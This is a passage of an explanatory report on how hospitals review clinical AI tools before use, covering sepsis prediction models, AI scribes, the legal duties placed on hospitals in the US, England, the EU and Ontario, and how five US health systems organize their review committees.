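# How hospitals review clinical AI before use, and how tools enter care without review

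## What hospitals review, and why approval of the product is not enough

Clinical AI is software that uses statistical or machine-learning models to inform, document or carry out patient care. Some tools estimate a patient's risk of getting worse, some read scans, and some draft the note after a consultation. A hospital's review is the set of checks it does on a tool before using it. Based on the results, the review committee can approve a use of the tool, attach conditions to it or refuse it.

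A model that warns of sepsis is a typical case for such a committee. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and it is a leading cause of death among US inpatients. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every few minutes and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a cut-off. One widely used model comes from Epic Systems, a leading US vendor of electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals ran the second version of the model in August 2025.

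Before a hospital switches on such a model, its committee has to ask what harm the tool could do, whether patient data is safe, and whether the tool works on this hospital's patients. If the model misses a case and staff have come to rely on it, treatment starts late. False alarms also cause harm. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who tire of alerts. A competing product, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, takes in 115 items per patient, including history, laboratory results and medications, and runs as a cloud application, according to the summary that the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), published with its clearance. The hospital needs to know where those items go and who can access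 them. Whether the model works locally is the hardest of the three questions to answer from documents alone, because the answer varies between hospitals.

### The kinds of tool

The sepsis model is one of several risk scores that Epic supplies inside the electronic health record. Others cover deterioration on the ward, readmission within 30 days and missed appointments. A hospital can use these scores as supplied or have them adjusted to its own past records. Because they are part of software the hospital already owns, there may be no separate purchase to prompt a review.

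Image-reading software, which marks or measures findings on scans, X-rays and slides, dominates the list of AI products that FDA has authorized. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years. They add that "authorization is not adoption", so the list is a poor guide to what hospitals use.

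An AI scribe, which the English NHS calls ambient voice technology, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* argues that hospitals should review scribes even though they look like office software, because the consequence of an error depends on what the note records and how others later use it. For example, a wrong drug dose in a note can reach the patient, just as a wrong alert can.

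General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot Chat, were not built for clinical work. They are hard to review because they have no fixed task. One doctor may use the chatbot to reword a letter and another to ask about a diagnosis, and a committee that tests the first use learns very little about the second.

Besides producing scores or text, agents take actions in hospital systems, such as placing an order or moving a case up a queue. An error may therefore change the record or the patient's care before anyone sees it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that pathology laboratories first run an agent where it cannot alter anything, then begin using it in real work only with human approval of its actions, limited privileges and a tested fallback.

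### Approval of a product and approval of a use

A regulator examines the manufacturer's evidence for a stated purpose and group of patients, then decides whether the manufacturer may sell the product. A hospital decides whether to approve a specific version of the tool for use on particular wards, with particular staff answering the alerts.

The Bayesian Health device, which FDA cleared on April 30, shows how much the decision to clear a device can differ from a hospital's decision to use it. FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to a sepsis tool already on the market. This route, called 510(k), accounts for 96% of the authorizations that Lee and Youn counted. The earlier tool was for patients whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis, while the new one monitors every adult in the emergency department or on the wards. The manufacturer tested it on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals.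 The device flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis (79.4%) in the right time window. The manufacturer's target was for the low end of the margin of error to exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. FDA still cleared the device, based on what it called the totality of its performance. Of the 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct. The device produced about 25 flags per 100 encounters, and about three of those were correct.

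None of this makes the clearance a mistake. Only about 3% of the encounters involved sepsis, and any alarm for a rare condition will be wrong much of the time. But a committee that checked only whether the device was cleared would not know that it failed to flag one case in five in time, or that the manufacturer has not validated it in children, in maternity units, in patients within 90 minutes of surgery or in trauma patients who are not yet stable. A hospital with a busy trauma service would want to know that before using the device. The manufacturer submitted a cybersecurity analysis, but FDA warned in its letter that clearance does not mean the device complies with other federal laws, so the hospital still has to settle the contract over patient data.

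Many tools never go through a device regulator at all. FDA regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out. The dividing line for software that advises clinicians is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance that the agency revised in January. Such software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

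- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and does not direct the decision.
- It lets the professional check the basis for the recommendation independently.

Small changes move a tool across this line. For example, FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device that FDA intends to oversee. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, because staff who must act at once have no time to check its reasoning. Warnings about drug interactions and ranked lists of treatment options can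 fall outside the device rules. Scribes and chatbots are less clear cases, and the law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots. If a tool is outside the device rules, the hospital may be the first party other than the vendor to test it.

Even a thorough regulator could not tell each hospital how well a model will work there, because hospitals differ in ways that change the result. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The chance that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it ranged from 82% at the University of Michigan to 92% at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have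 caught fewer than 60% of its cases. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own records, which may explain some of the difference in scores, but a hospital still cannot copy another's cut-off.

Differences in patients explain part of the gap. The model did worse at the two specialist referral centers, where more sepsis begins after admission and patients have more complicated illnesses. An earlier study of the first version also found weaker results at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

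The timing of blood tests also explains part of the difference between hospitals. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how fast they draw and process one. This left 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory without a usable prediction before onset.

Whether an accurate alert helps patients also depends on staffing and workflow. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops in the following 12 hours, which is easier on a ward with a nurse free to screen them. The best-known evidence of benefit also depends on how staff respond: CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of the Bayesian Health system at five hospitals, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians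 acted on its alerts. Staffing limits matter for other conditions too. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) describes a model used to detect a weak heart from an electrocardiogram and refer patients for an ultrasound scan. A cut-off that suits a referral clinic could overwhelm the scanning service if general practices used it, because so few of their patients have the condition.

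The vendor's own figures are sometimes accurate, but hospitals cannot rely on them alone. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect, and the independent results fit that reasonably well. Results for Epic's other models are mixed. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies and found that three models scored below the company's figures. The first sepsis model scored 0.65 against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, and an end-of-life model scored 0.76 against 0.89. The third, a readmission model, fell only slightly short, and some of the studies of it covered only special groups such as cancer patients. The pooled score for Epic's deterioration model matched the company's published average almost exactly, but individual studies ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a committee cannot tell from even an accurate average how well the model will perform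 at its own hospital.

Those who write about hospital practice therefore hold the hospital responsible for validating clinical AI. *AI Governance*, from the US nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a "flipped responsibility", in which the health system, not the vendor or regulator, is accountable for validation. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, reach the same view from experience at UW Health in Wisconsin, but they allow an exception. Their committee does not necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well known, as with software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal images. This exception is a sensible way to save effort, provided the hospital resembles the places where the manufacturer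 tested the device. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* asks for local validation whenever patients, equipment or workflow differ materially from those in the original tests.

### The sequence of checks

A hospital that carries out the full review takes the checks in roughly this order:

1. **Request:** someone asks for the tool and states what it is for.
2. **Registration:** the hospital enters it in the register, its list of every AI tool in use or proposed, with an owner, purpose, version and status for each.
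3. **Risk tier:** the committee assigns the use a level of possible harm, which sets how much review it gets.
4. **Security review:** specialists check where patient data goes, who can reach it, and how someone could attack or misuse the tool.
5. **Local validation:** analysts test its accuracy on the hospital's own patients and records.
6. **Silent trial:** the tool runs on live data while its output stays hidden from the staff who give care.
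7. **Pilot:** a few teams use it in real care, with measurements and a date for a decision.
8. **Decision:** the committee approves, sets conditions or refuses.
9. **Monitoring:** the hospital keeps measuring until it retires the tool.

A gate is a point where the hospital can stop the tool. The order of the review steps keeps the tool's output away from patient care until the pilot. Once a tool is in use, it is hard to go back and test it silently. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts and could not switch them off.

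There is wide agreement on the main steps of review. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 published frameworks and found validation or evaluation in 18, risk assessment in 17, data governance in 17 and monitoring in 16. However, the agreement is mostly among experts. Fourteen of the 19 frameworks scored three or lower out of seven for the methods behind them, and 17 scored that low for how practical they were to carry out. Some steps also have no standard method. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes silent trials as a useful step between tests on old records and live use, but says hospitals and researchers still run them in very different ways.

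### How a tool misses review

Tools enter care without these checks in three ways. A staff member may bring one in, as when a doctor pastes a referral letter into ChatGPT. A department or management may adopt one without sending the committee a request, as when radiology buys a program from its own budget or executives sign a contract for the whole hospital. A tool may also arrive as a feature of software the hospital already owns, such as a new summary button after an update.

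Even a careful committee can miss tools that enter by the last route. Liao and colleagues were confident that their committee knew of every tool built in-house and every large deployment, because the hospital's IT staff had to help with those. They were less sure about AI embedded in a broader product whose vendor does not market it as an algorithm, and acknowledged that some might be in use without the committee's knowledge.

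Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is the use of an AI tool for hospital work without the hospital's approval. Because the hospital approves uses rather than products, the term also covers using an approved tool for another purpose. For example, if an AI scribe is approved only for outpatient clinics, a ward team that drafts discharge summaries with it is using it without approval.

Approving a tool without testing it clinically is a separate failing. The hospital knows about the tool, has a contract for it and may have done a full security review, but has never measured how well the tool performs on its own patients. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools this way. An untested tool also counts as approved when executives with the authority to approve it order its rollout, because the staff who use it are following instructions.

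Unapproved use and approval without local testing call for different responses. With unapproved use, patient data may have gone to a company that has no business associate agreement, the contract US privacy law requires before a vendor may handle patient data for a hospital, and the hospital may not be able to tell whose data it was. With an approved but untested tool, the hospital at least knows the vendor and version, and can still validate the tool locally, though the results will be less reliable than those of a test before launch. With a sepsis model, for example, live alerts may change when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. Researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so the model can look more accurate than it is.

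## The rules that place duties on the hospital

The law requires a hospital to protect any patient data that a clinical AI tool uses. US hospitals must also look for discrimination in the tools that guide care, and hospitals in England must document a safety assessment before a tool goes live. None of the US federal rules described here specifically requires a hospital to measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients. That expectation comes from professional guidance and a voluntary certificate.

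### United States: the risk analysis for patient data

HIPAA is the US health privacy law, and its Security Rule requires a hospital to analyze the risks to all the electronic patient information it holds. The analysis has to cover leaks, unauthorized changes and loss of access. The rule is older than today's clinical AI but applies to any system that handles patient information. When an AI scribe sends recordings to a vendor's servers, the hospital has to include those servers in its analysis. The vendor has to analyze its own risks too, but its analysis does not replace the hospital's.

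Regulators penalize hospitals and other health organizations for neglecting risk analysis. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's review of four settlements over ransomware attacks, notes that all four involved a failure to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis. A hospital that has never included its AI tools in its risk analysis has a similar gap.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule that would require inventories of technology, multi-factor authentication, wider encryption and a yearly compliance audit. Hospitals objected to the cost and the timetable, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw the proposal (Fierce Healthcare, *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*). HHS has moved its target for a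 final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm note *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) predicts that only some of the proposals will survive. The existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime (Clark Hill, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*).

### United States: the search for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. This covers nearly every US hospital, because nearly all of them take Medicare or Medicaid payments. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The current text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. A paper flowchart for triage therefore counts, as does a sepsis model.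 The hospital has three duties:

- **Not to discriminate** on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. This has applied since July 5, 2024.
- **To identify** tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics. This has applied since May 1, 2025, and it is a continuing duty of reasonable effort.
- **To reduce the risk** of discrimination from each tool it identifies, again by reasonable effort and since the same date.

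Many risk scores use age or sex, so the second duty can produce a long list, but the hospital does not have to treat every entry alike. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained its approach in a letter to hospitals and insurers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The office regards race as a more suspect input than age, which often has a sound clinical purpose and may need little mitigation. If a tool uses none of the listed characteristics, the hospital does not have to list it, but the hospital still breaks the law if it discriminates through the tool.

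The same letter describes how the office would judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable. The office would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It would also consider whether the hospital had customized the tool, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating the tools it adopts. Suggested steps include asking vendors which input variables their tools use, keeping an internal register, and testing whether a tool's output changes when only the entry for race or sex changes.

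An older equation for kidney function is an example of what the office means. It gives different results depending on whether the clinician selects "Black" or "non-Black", and its use has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. A hospital can switch to the newer equation, which doesn't adjust for race. Some tools have no such replacement. Pulse oximeters, for example, can overstate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so the letter suggests training staff to look at other signs of respiratory distress as well.

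Hospitals still have the legal duty, but it is less certain that HHS will enforce it. The letter dates from January 10, 2025, ten days before the administration changed. That spring the American College of Radiology told its members that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and that its enforcement plans had become less clear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS's June 2 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the rule on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. HHS also announced that it would keep enforcing the protections that the ruling left in place.

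### United States: what vendors and regulators no longer supply

To search for discrimination, a hospital has to know what goes into a model. Since January 2025, a company that wants federal certification for its electronic health record has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it supplies. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the federal rules, lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, who it is for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, and how well it performs.

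This requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The federal office for health information technology, ONC, removed it in a final rule, HTI-5, released on October 26. The rule also ends the vendor's duty to apply risk management to these tools. ONC's general aim is to reduce the burden on developers (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams.

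On hospital review, the critics have the better argument. A review committee can use a description of training data, even if a nurse answering an alert cannot. The hospital keeps its duty under Section 1557 but loses a federal guarantee of the facts it needs to fulfil that duty. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into the purchase agreement and require them again at every model update. This is easiest with a new purchase. A hospital partway through a long contract for its record system has less leverage, so it would do well to save the existing disclosures before they disappear.

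FDA cannot fill the whole gap, because much decision support software falls outside its device rules. Its January 2026 guidance on which software those rules cover is mainly for developers and gives hospitals no duties as users, but a committee can use it to judge whether FDA is likely to have examined a tool. The guidance replaced a 2022 version and leaves more tools unexamined. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, FDA will now not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other conditions.

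One of those conditions is that the professional can check the basis for a recommendation. The developer can meet it by displaying the software's reasoning, but whether a doctor with 20 patients reads it depends on staffing and training, which only the hospital controls.

### United States: the Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The closest thing to a national standard for hospital review of AI in the United States is voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, the country's largest accreditor of hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two formed a partnership in June 2025 and published their first joint guidance that September. In it, they ask hospitals to have AI policies and a governance structure, protect privacy and inform patients, secure their data, monitor the quality of tools, report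 safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

CHAI followed in May 2026 with playbooks that turn the guidance into procedures, and in June the Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas it covers:

- governance
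- effective data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

The certificate applies to the organization. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) stresses that the Joint Commission does not evaluate individual AI products or whether a particular use of one is appropriate. A vendor therefore cannot claim that its sepsis model is "Joint Commission certified", and a certified hospital still has to review each new tool.

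Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, received the first certificate. Healthcare Dive reports that certification took three weeks, although the system had been using its internal framework for four years. The system checks every potential tool against seven governance "pillars" before clinical use. Three weeks may be enough to establish that the framework exists and that staff follow it, but it is hardly enough to measure how well each tool works at 18 hospitals, so the certificate is better evidence of an orderly process than of accurate tools. Hospitals pay for certification according to their type and size, so a small hospital's lack of a certificate may reflect its budget more than the quality of its review.

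### England: a safety case and a data protection assessment

England comes closer than the United States to requiring a review by law. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, NHS trusts must follow DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for organizations that deploy health IT. Before a system goes live, the trust has to identify how the system could harm patients, record each hazard and the measures against it in a hazard log, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, approves the work. The trust has to update these documents when the system or its use changes.

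A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer. The trust needs both sets of documents because the manufacturer cannot know the local setting. For example, the manufacturer of an AI scribe can list "omits a drug allergy" as a hazard, but only the trust knows whether a pharmacist will check the note before anyone prescribes from it. DCB0160 requires the trust to assess and control hazards, but does not specify a test of the tool's accuracy on local patients.

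Data protection law separately requires the trust to complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale use of health records normally qualifies. For scribes, NHS England offers a template alongside its guidance for trusts, *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. The trust still has to fill in where recordings go, how long the vendor keeps them and what patients are told.

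NHS England also runs a registry of scribe suppliers. It opened in January 2026, seven months after NHS England warned trusts about scribes that did not meet its standards. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their entries are complete. It endorses none of the suppliers, though a trust could easily mistake the registry for an approved list. Each trust has to do its own buying and checks.

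### England: scribes that are no longer medical devices

On July 29, 2026, the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices, which had been unclear to suppliers and trusts. Under its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026), a product falls outside the device rules if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarize a consultation, draft a letter or discharge summary, or suggest clinical codes for terms used in the conversation, with a clinician reviewing the result.

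Nine worked examples show that a small change in a tool's functions or marketing can make it a medical device. A scribe that summarizes a conversation is not a device, but it becomes one if it has a "generated insights" button that suggests diagnoses, even with a disclaimer on the screen. An agent that saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review is also a device. Even the scribe that only summarizes becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", so a trust has to read the sales material as well as the technical description.

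The Royal College of Physicians objected to the guidance. Its statement, *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, points out that the registry had previously required suppliers to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argue that the ruling relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

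The objection is fair, but the old requirement protected trusts less than it may seem. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so a Class I registration never meant that anyone independent had tested the scribe. The bigger loss is the duties that device law places on manufacturers after sale, such as reporting serious incidents to the regulator. For an exempt scribe, the trust has to get similar commitments by contract.

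The trust's own duties do not depend on whether a scribe is a device. DCB0160 covers health IT in general, and data protection law covers any processing of patient data. A letter that NHS England and MHRA sent to trusts on the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), confirms that trusts remain responsible for safe deployment. It does not name DCB0160, but it expects boards to assure themselves that the trust has:

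- clinical safety, information governance and digital assurance processes to support the deployment
- clinicians who review and approve what the scribe writes before anyone relies on it for care
- training for staff on the scribe's limits, including its inaccuracies
- clear incident reporting, and continuing monitoring of risks and benefits
- a process for reviewing new functions that could turn the product into a device
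- contract rights to audit the supplier and deal with poor performance, including when the AI model is updated

The check on new functions will probably need the most attention. MHRA notes that makers can quickly add features to products built on general-purpose language models. A trust may approve a summarizer in March and find in June that an update has added suggested diagnoses. The manufacturer then has to comply with device law, but the trust has to notice the change and decide whether to switch the feature off. Misuse by staff, however, does not in itself give the product a new intended purpose. If doctors start treating summaries as diagnostic advice, the product can remain outside the device rules while the risk to patients rises, and the trust has to catch that through its own safety process.

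### European Union: duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital is normally a deployer. Article 26 gives deployers duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment and systems for triaging emergency patients. The hospital will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
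- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell its staff before it puts such a system into use at work

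The requirement on input data comes closest to local validation. To judge whether its data suits a model, a hospital must compare its patients and equipment with those the provider had in mind. But Article 26 does not require the hospital to measure the model's accuracy.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, and a year later for AI in medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. EU data protection law already applies, but hospitals should check the current text of the Act to confirm when these duties begin for each tool.

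### Ontario: what the privacy commissioner expects

Ontario's health privacy act makes a hospital the custodian of its patients' information, and the hospital stays accountable when a vendor handles that information for it. The province's privacy commissioner spelled out what this means for AI in a letter to a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool had recorded a clinical meeting. The letter, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025), lists ten components that a hospital's AI framework should include:

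1. an AI governance committee
2. policies, practices and procedures
3. training and awareness
4. initial and ongoing assessment, monitoring and testing
5. a framework for managing AI risk
6. human oversight
7. a way to make complaints and inquiries
8. procedures for recourse, reporting and notification
9. confidentiality and end-user agreements
10. contractual safeguards

The list resembles the Joint Commission's but puts more emphasis on what patients can do when something goes wrong. It is a recommendation, but the act legally requires hospitals to protect patient information, so a hospital that ignored the list will find it harder to argue after a breach that its precautions were reasonable. In January 2026 the commissioner published guidance on AI scribes for the whole health sector, advising a privacy impact assessment before a scribe is used. Under the guidance, the custodian remains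 responsible.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who it binds | What the hospital must show | Law or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals and their vendors | An accurate, thorough risk analysis that includes AI tools handling patient data | Law; stricter version not expected before July 2027 |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools (US) | Hospitals that receive federal money | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age and similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | Law; fully applicable since May 1, 2025 |
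| FDA decision support guidance (US) | No one directly; explains device law to developers | Nothing; helps a hospital tell whether FDA oversees a tool | Non-binding guidance on a binding law; January 2026 |
| Federal disclosure rule for predictive tools (US) | Vendors of certified record systems | Nothing; the hospital must ask for the facts by contract once the rule ends | Law until December 28, 2026 |
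| Joint Commission certification (US) | Hospitals that apply | Sound practice in five areas, across the organization | Voluntary; since June 2026 |
| DCB0160 (England) | NHS organizations that deploy health IT | A hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer's approval | Mandatory standard |
| Data protection impact assessment (UK) | Organizations that decide how to use the data | An assessment completed before high-risk processing starts | Law |
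| Scribe supplier registry (England) | Suppliers that join | Nothing; a listing does not replace the trust's own checks | Voluntary; since January 2026 |
| MHRA scribe guidance (Great Britain) | No one directly; explains device law to manufacturers | Under the accompanying NHS England letter, that it knows the product's functions and reviews changes to them | Non-binding guidance on a binding law; July 29, 2026 |
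| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | Hospitals that use high-risk AI | Human oversight, suitable input data, monitoring and logs | Law; dates agreed in May 2026 are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
| Health privacy act and commissioner's guidance (Ontario) | Hospitals, as custodians | Protection of patient information; a framework with the ten components is the recommended way | The act is law; the framework and scribe guidance are recommendations |

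## Setting up the committee, the register and the request form

The rules mostly leave it to the hospital to decide how to organize a review. The hospital has to decide which tools need a request, who can stop a tool, and where to record the outcome. In outline, a staff member fills in a request form, the hospital enters the tool in its register, and the review committee decides whether the tool can go on to the next check.

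### Five committees compared

Five US health systems have described their arrangements in enough detail to compare. Liao and colleagues cover UW Health in Wisconsin, and *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) covers UC Davis Health in California. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, sets out its design in its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*. *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic board for software that Mayo's own staff build. Duke Health in North Carolina runs a program called ABCDS (Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support) Oversight. Duke AI Health gives the program's registration rule in *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* and the committee's membership in *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*.

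| Health system | What triggers review | Who sits on the committee | Force of the decision | Tools covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health | A proposal to use AI or a predictive model in care, patient access or bed planning | Clinicians, data scientists, IT and operations staff, ethics and equity members | A tool needs approval before launch | Home-built and purchased; some FDA-approved devices are exempt |
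| Michigan Medicine | A request for IT resources, or a plan to put AI into a clinical or operational workflow | Nine voting units, including nursing, radiology and pathology informatics, ethics, quality and IT | Endorsement, which guides IT on what to support | All AI for patient care and hospital operations |
| UC Davis Health | Any advanced model meant for clinical decisions or clinical research | Clinicians, statisticians, epidemiologists, IT, operations, equity and compliance staff | The committee approves, declines or withdraws a model | Home-built, purchased and supplied by Epic |
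| Mayo Clinic | A digital health tool that Mayo staff are developing | Mostly practicing physicians, with legal, business, research and engineering experts | Advice only | Home-built |
| Duke Health | Any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care | Informatics, data science, nursing, surgery, legal and research ethics leaders | A tool must register and pass checkpoints | Home-built and purchased, including simple formulas and rules based on guidelines |

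At Michigan, a request goes first to the committee's co-chairs. They meet the requester, check that the hospital doesn't already have something similar, ask whether a current vendor offers it, and confirm that there is reliable data to test it on. The committee then votes to endorse or defer the request. At least six of the nine voting units must be present and the vote must be unanimous, so any unit present can block a tool. Nursing informatics, for example, could block a new alert that nurses would have to answer. The charter asks every unit to send someone, but the vote can go ahead with three units absent, and nursing or ethics could be among them.

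UC Davis asks whether the hospital wants a tool before asking whether the tool is good enough, so that statisticians don't test a model that no department is prepared to use. In the S.M.A.R.T. stage (specific, measurable, aligned, realistic, transformative), reviewers ask what objective the tool serves, whether the affected departments support it, and how the hospital will distinguish the tool's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. A proposal that fails goes back to its sponsor. In the S.A.F.E. stage (safety, accuracy, fairness, evidence), reviewers ask, among other things, whether the developer tested the model on similar patients and whether it works equally well for vulnerable groups.

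UW Health also saves work by splitting its request form in two. The requester answers the basic questions, and the committee then considers the proposed use. If the committee is interested, it sets up a subcommittee for that tool, with the expertise to complete the rest of the form. The subcommittee keeps meeting after launch to monitor the tool.

Mayo's board has the narrower job of assessing whether FDA's device rules are likely to cover a home-built tool and recommending ways to control the risks. Most proposals fall outside the device rules and get a fast-track answer, for which the team spends a few hours describing its tool and regulatory experts spend about 30 minutes on it. The rest get a full review, which often takes about two weeks. The board's advice then goes to other committees, IT, lawyers and executives. A fast-track answer settles a tool's legal status but not whether it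 works. Loufek and colleagues explain that hospitals already had processes for purchased software and for research, but not for home-built tools. A hospital that copied only this board would have no committee for the products it buys.

Few of the published decisions are refusals. By 2022, UW Health had overseen ten launches and two retirements, and had stopped one tool before launch because it performed poorly. UC Davis had evaluated 20 models by the time Williams and colleagues wrote. It approved 14, some on condition of a successful pilot, after sending 11 of the 14 for extra statistical analysis. It declined to proceed with another because the departments involved did not agree on it, and withdrew one more over doubts about the fairness of its inputs. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke was managing 52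 models in 2022, but that figure does not show how many it had refused. The program's director told Hujber, in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, that if a tool creates more risk than benefit, "we do not move forward". A low refusal count could mean that weak proposals never reach a vote or that the committee approves nearly everything it sees.

### One central committee or several

UW Health started with the decentralized approach, setting up a separate workgroup for each tool. The clinicians and analysts in each group knew the problem well and could move quickly. After several launches, the hospital found that nobody could see all the models at once and that standards varied, so it added a central committee and kept the workgroups as subcommittees. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) found that published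 frameworks recommend the same structure, an executive committee with specialist panels under it. Duke has three such panels, for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring.

The main risk of a central committee is delay. Mayo had to add experts to keep its board from slowing reviews, and Michigan's committee meets once a month for 90 minutes. If approval takes too long, departments have a reason to bypass the committee. The UW arrangement handles this reasonably well because the central committee sets the standard and oversees the process, while people close to the work do the testing.

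### A new body or an existing one

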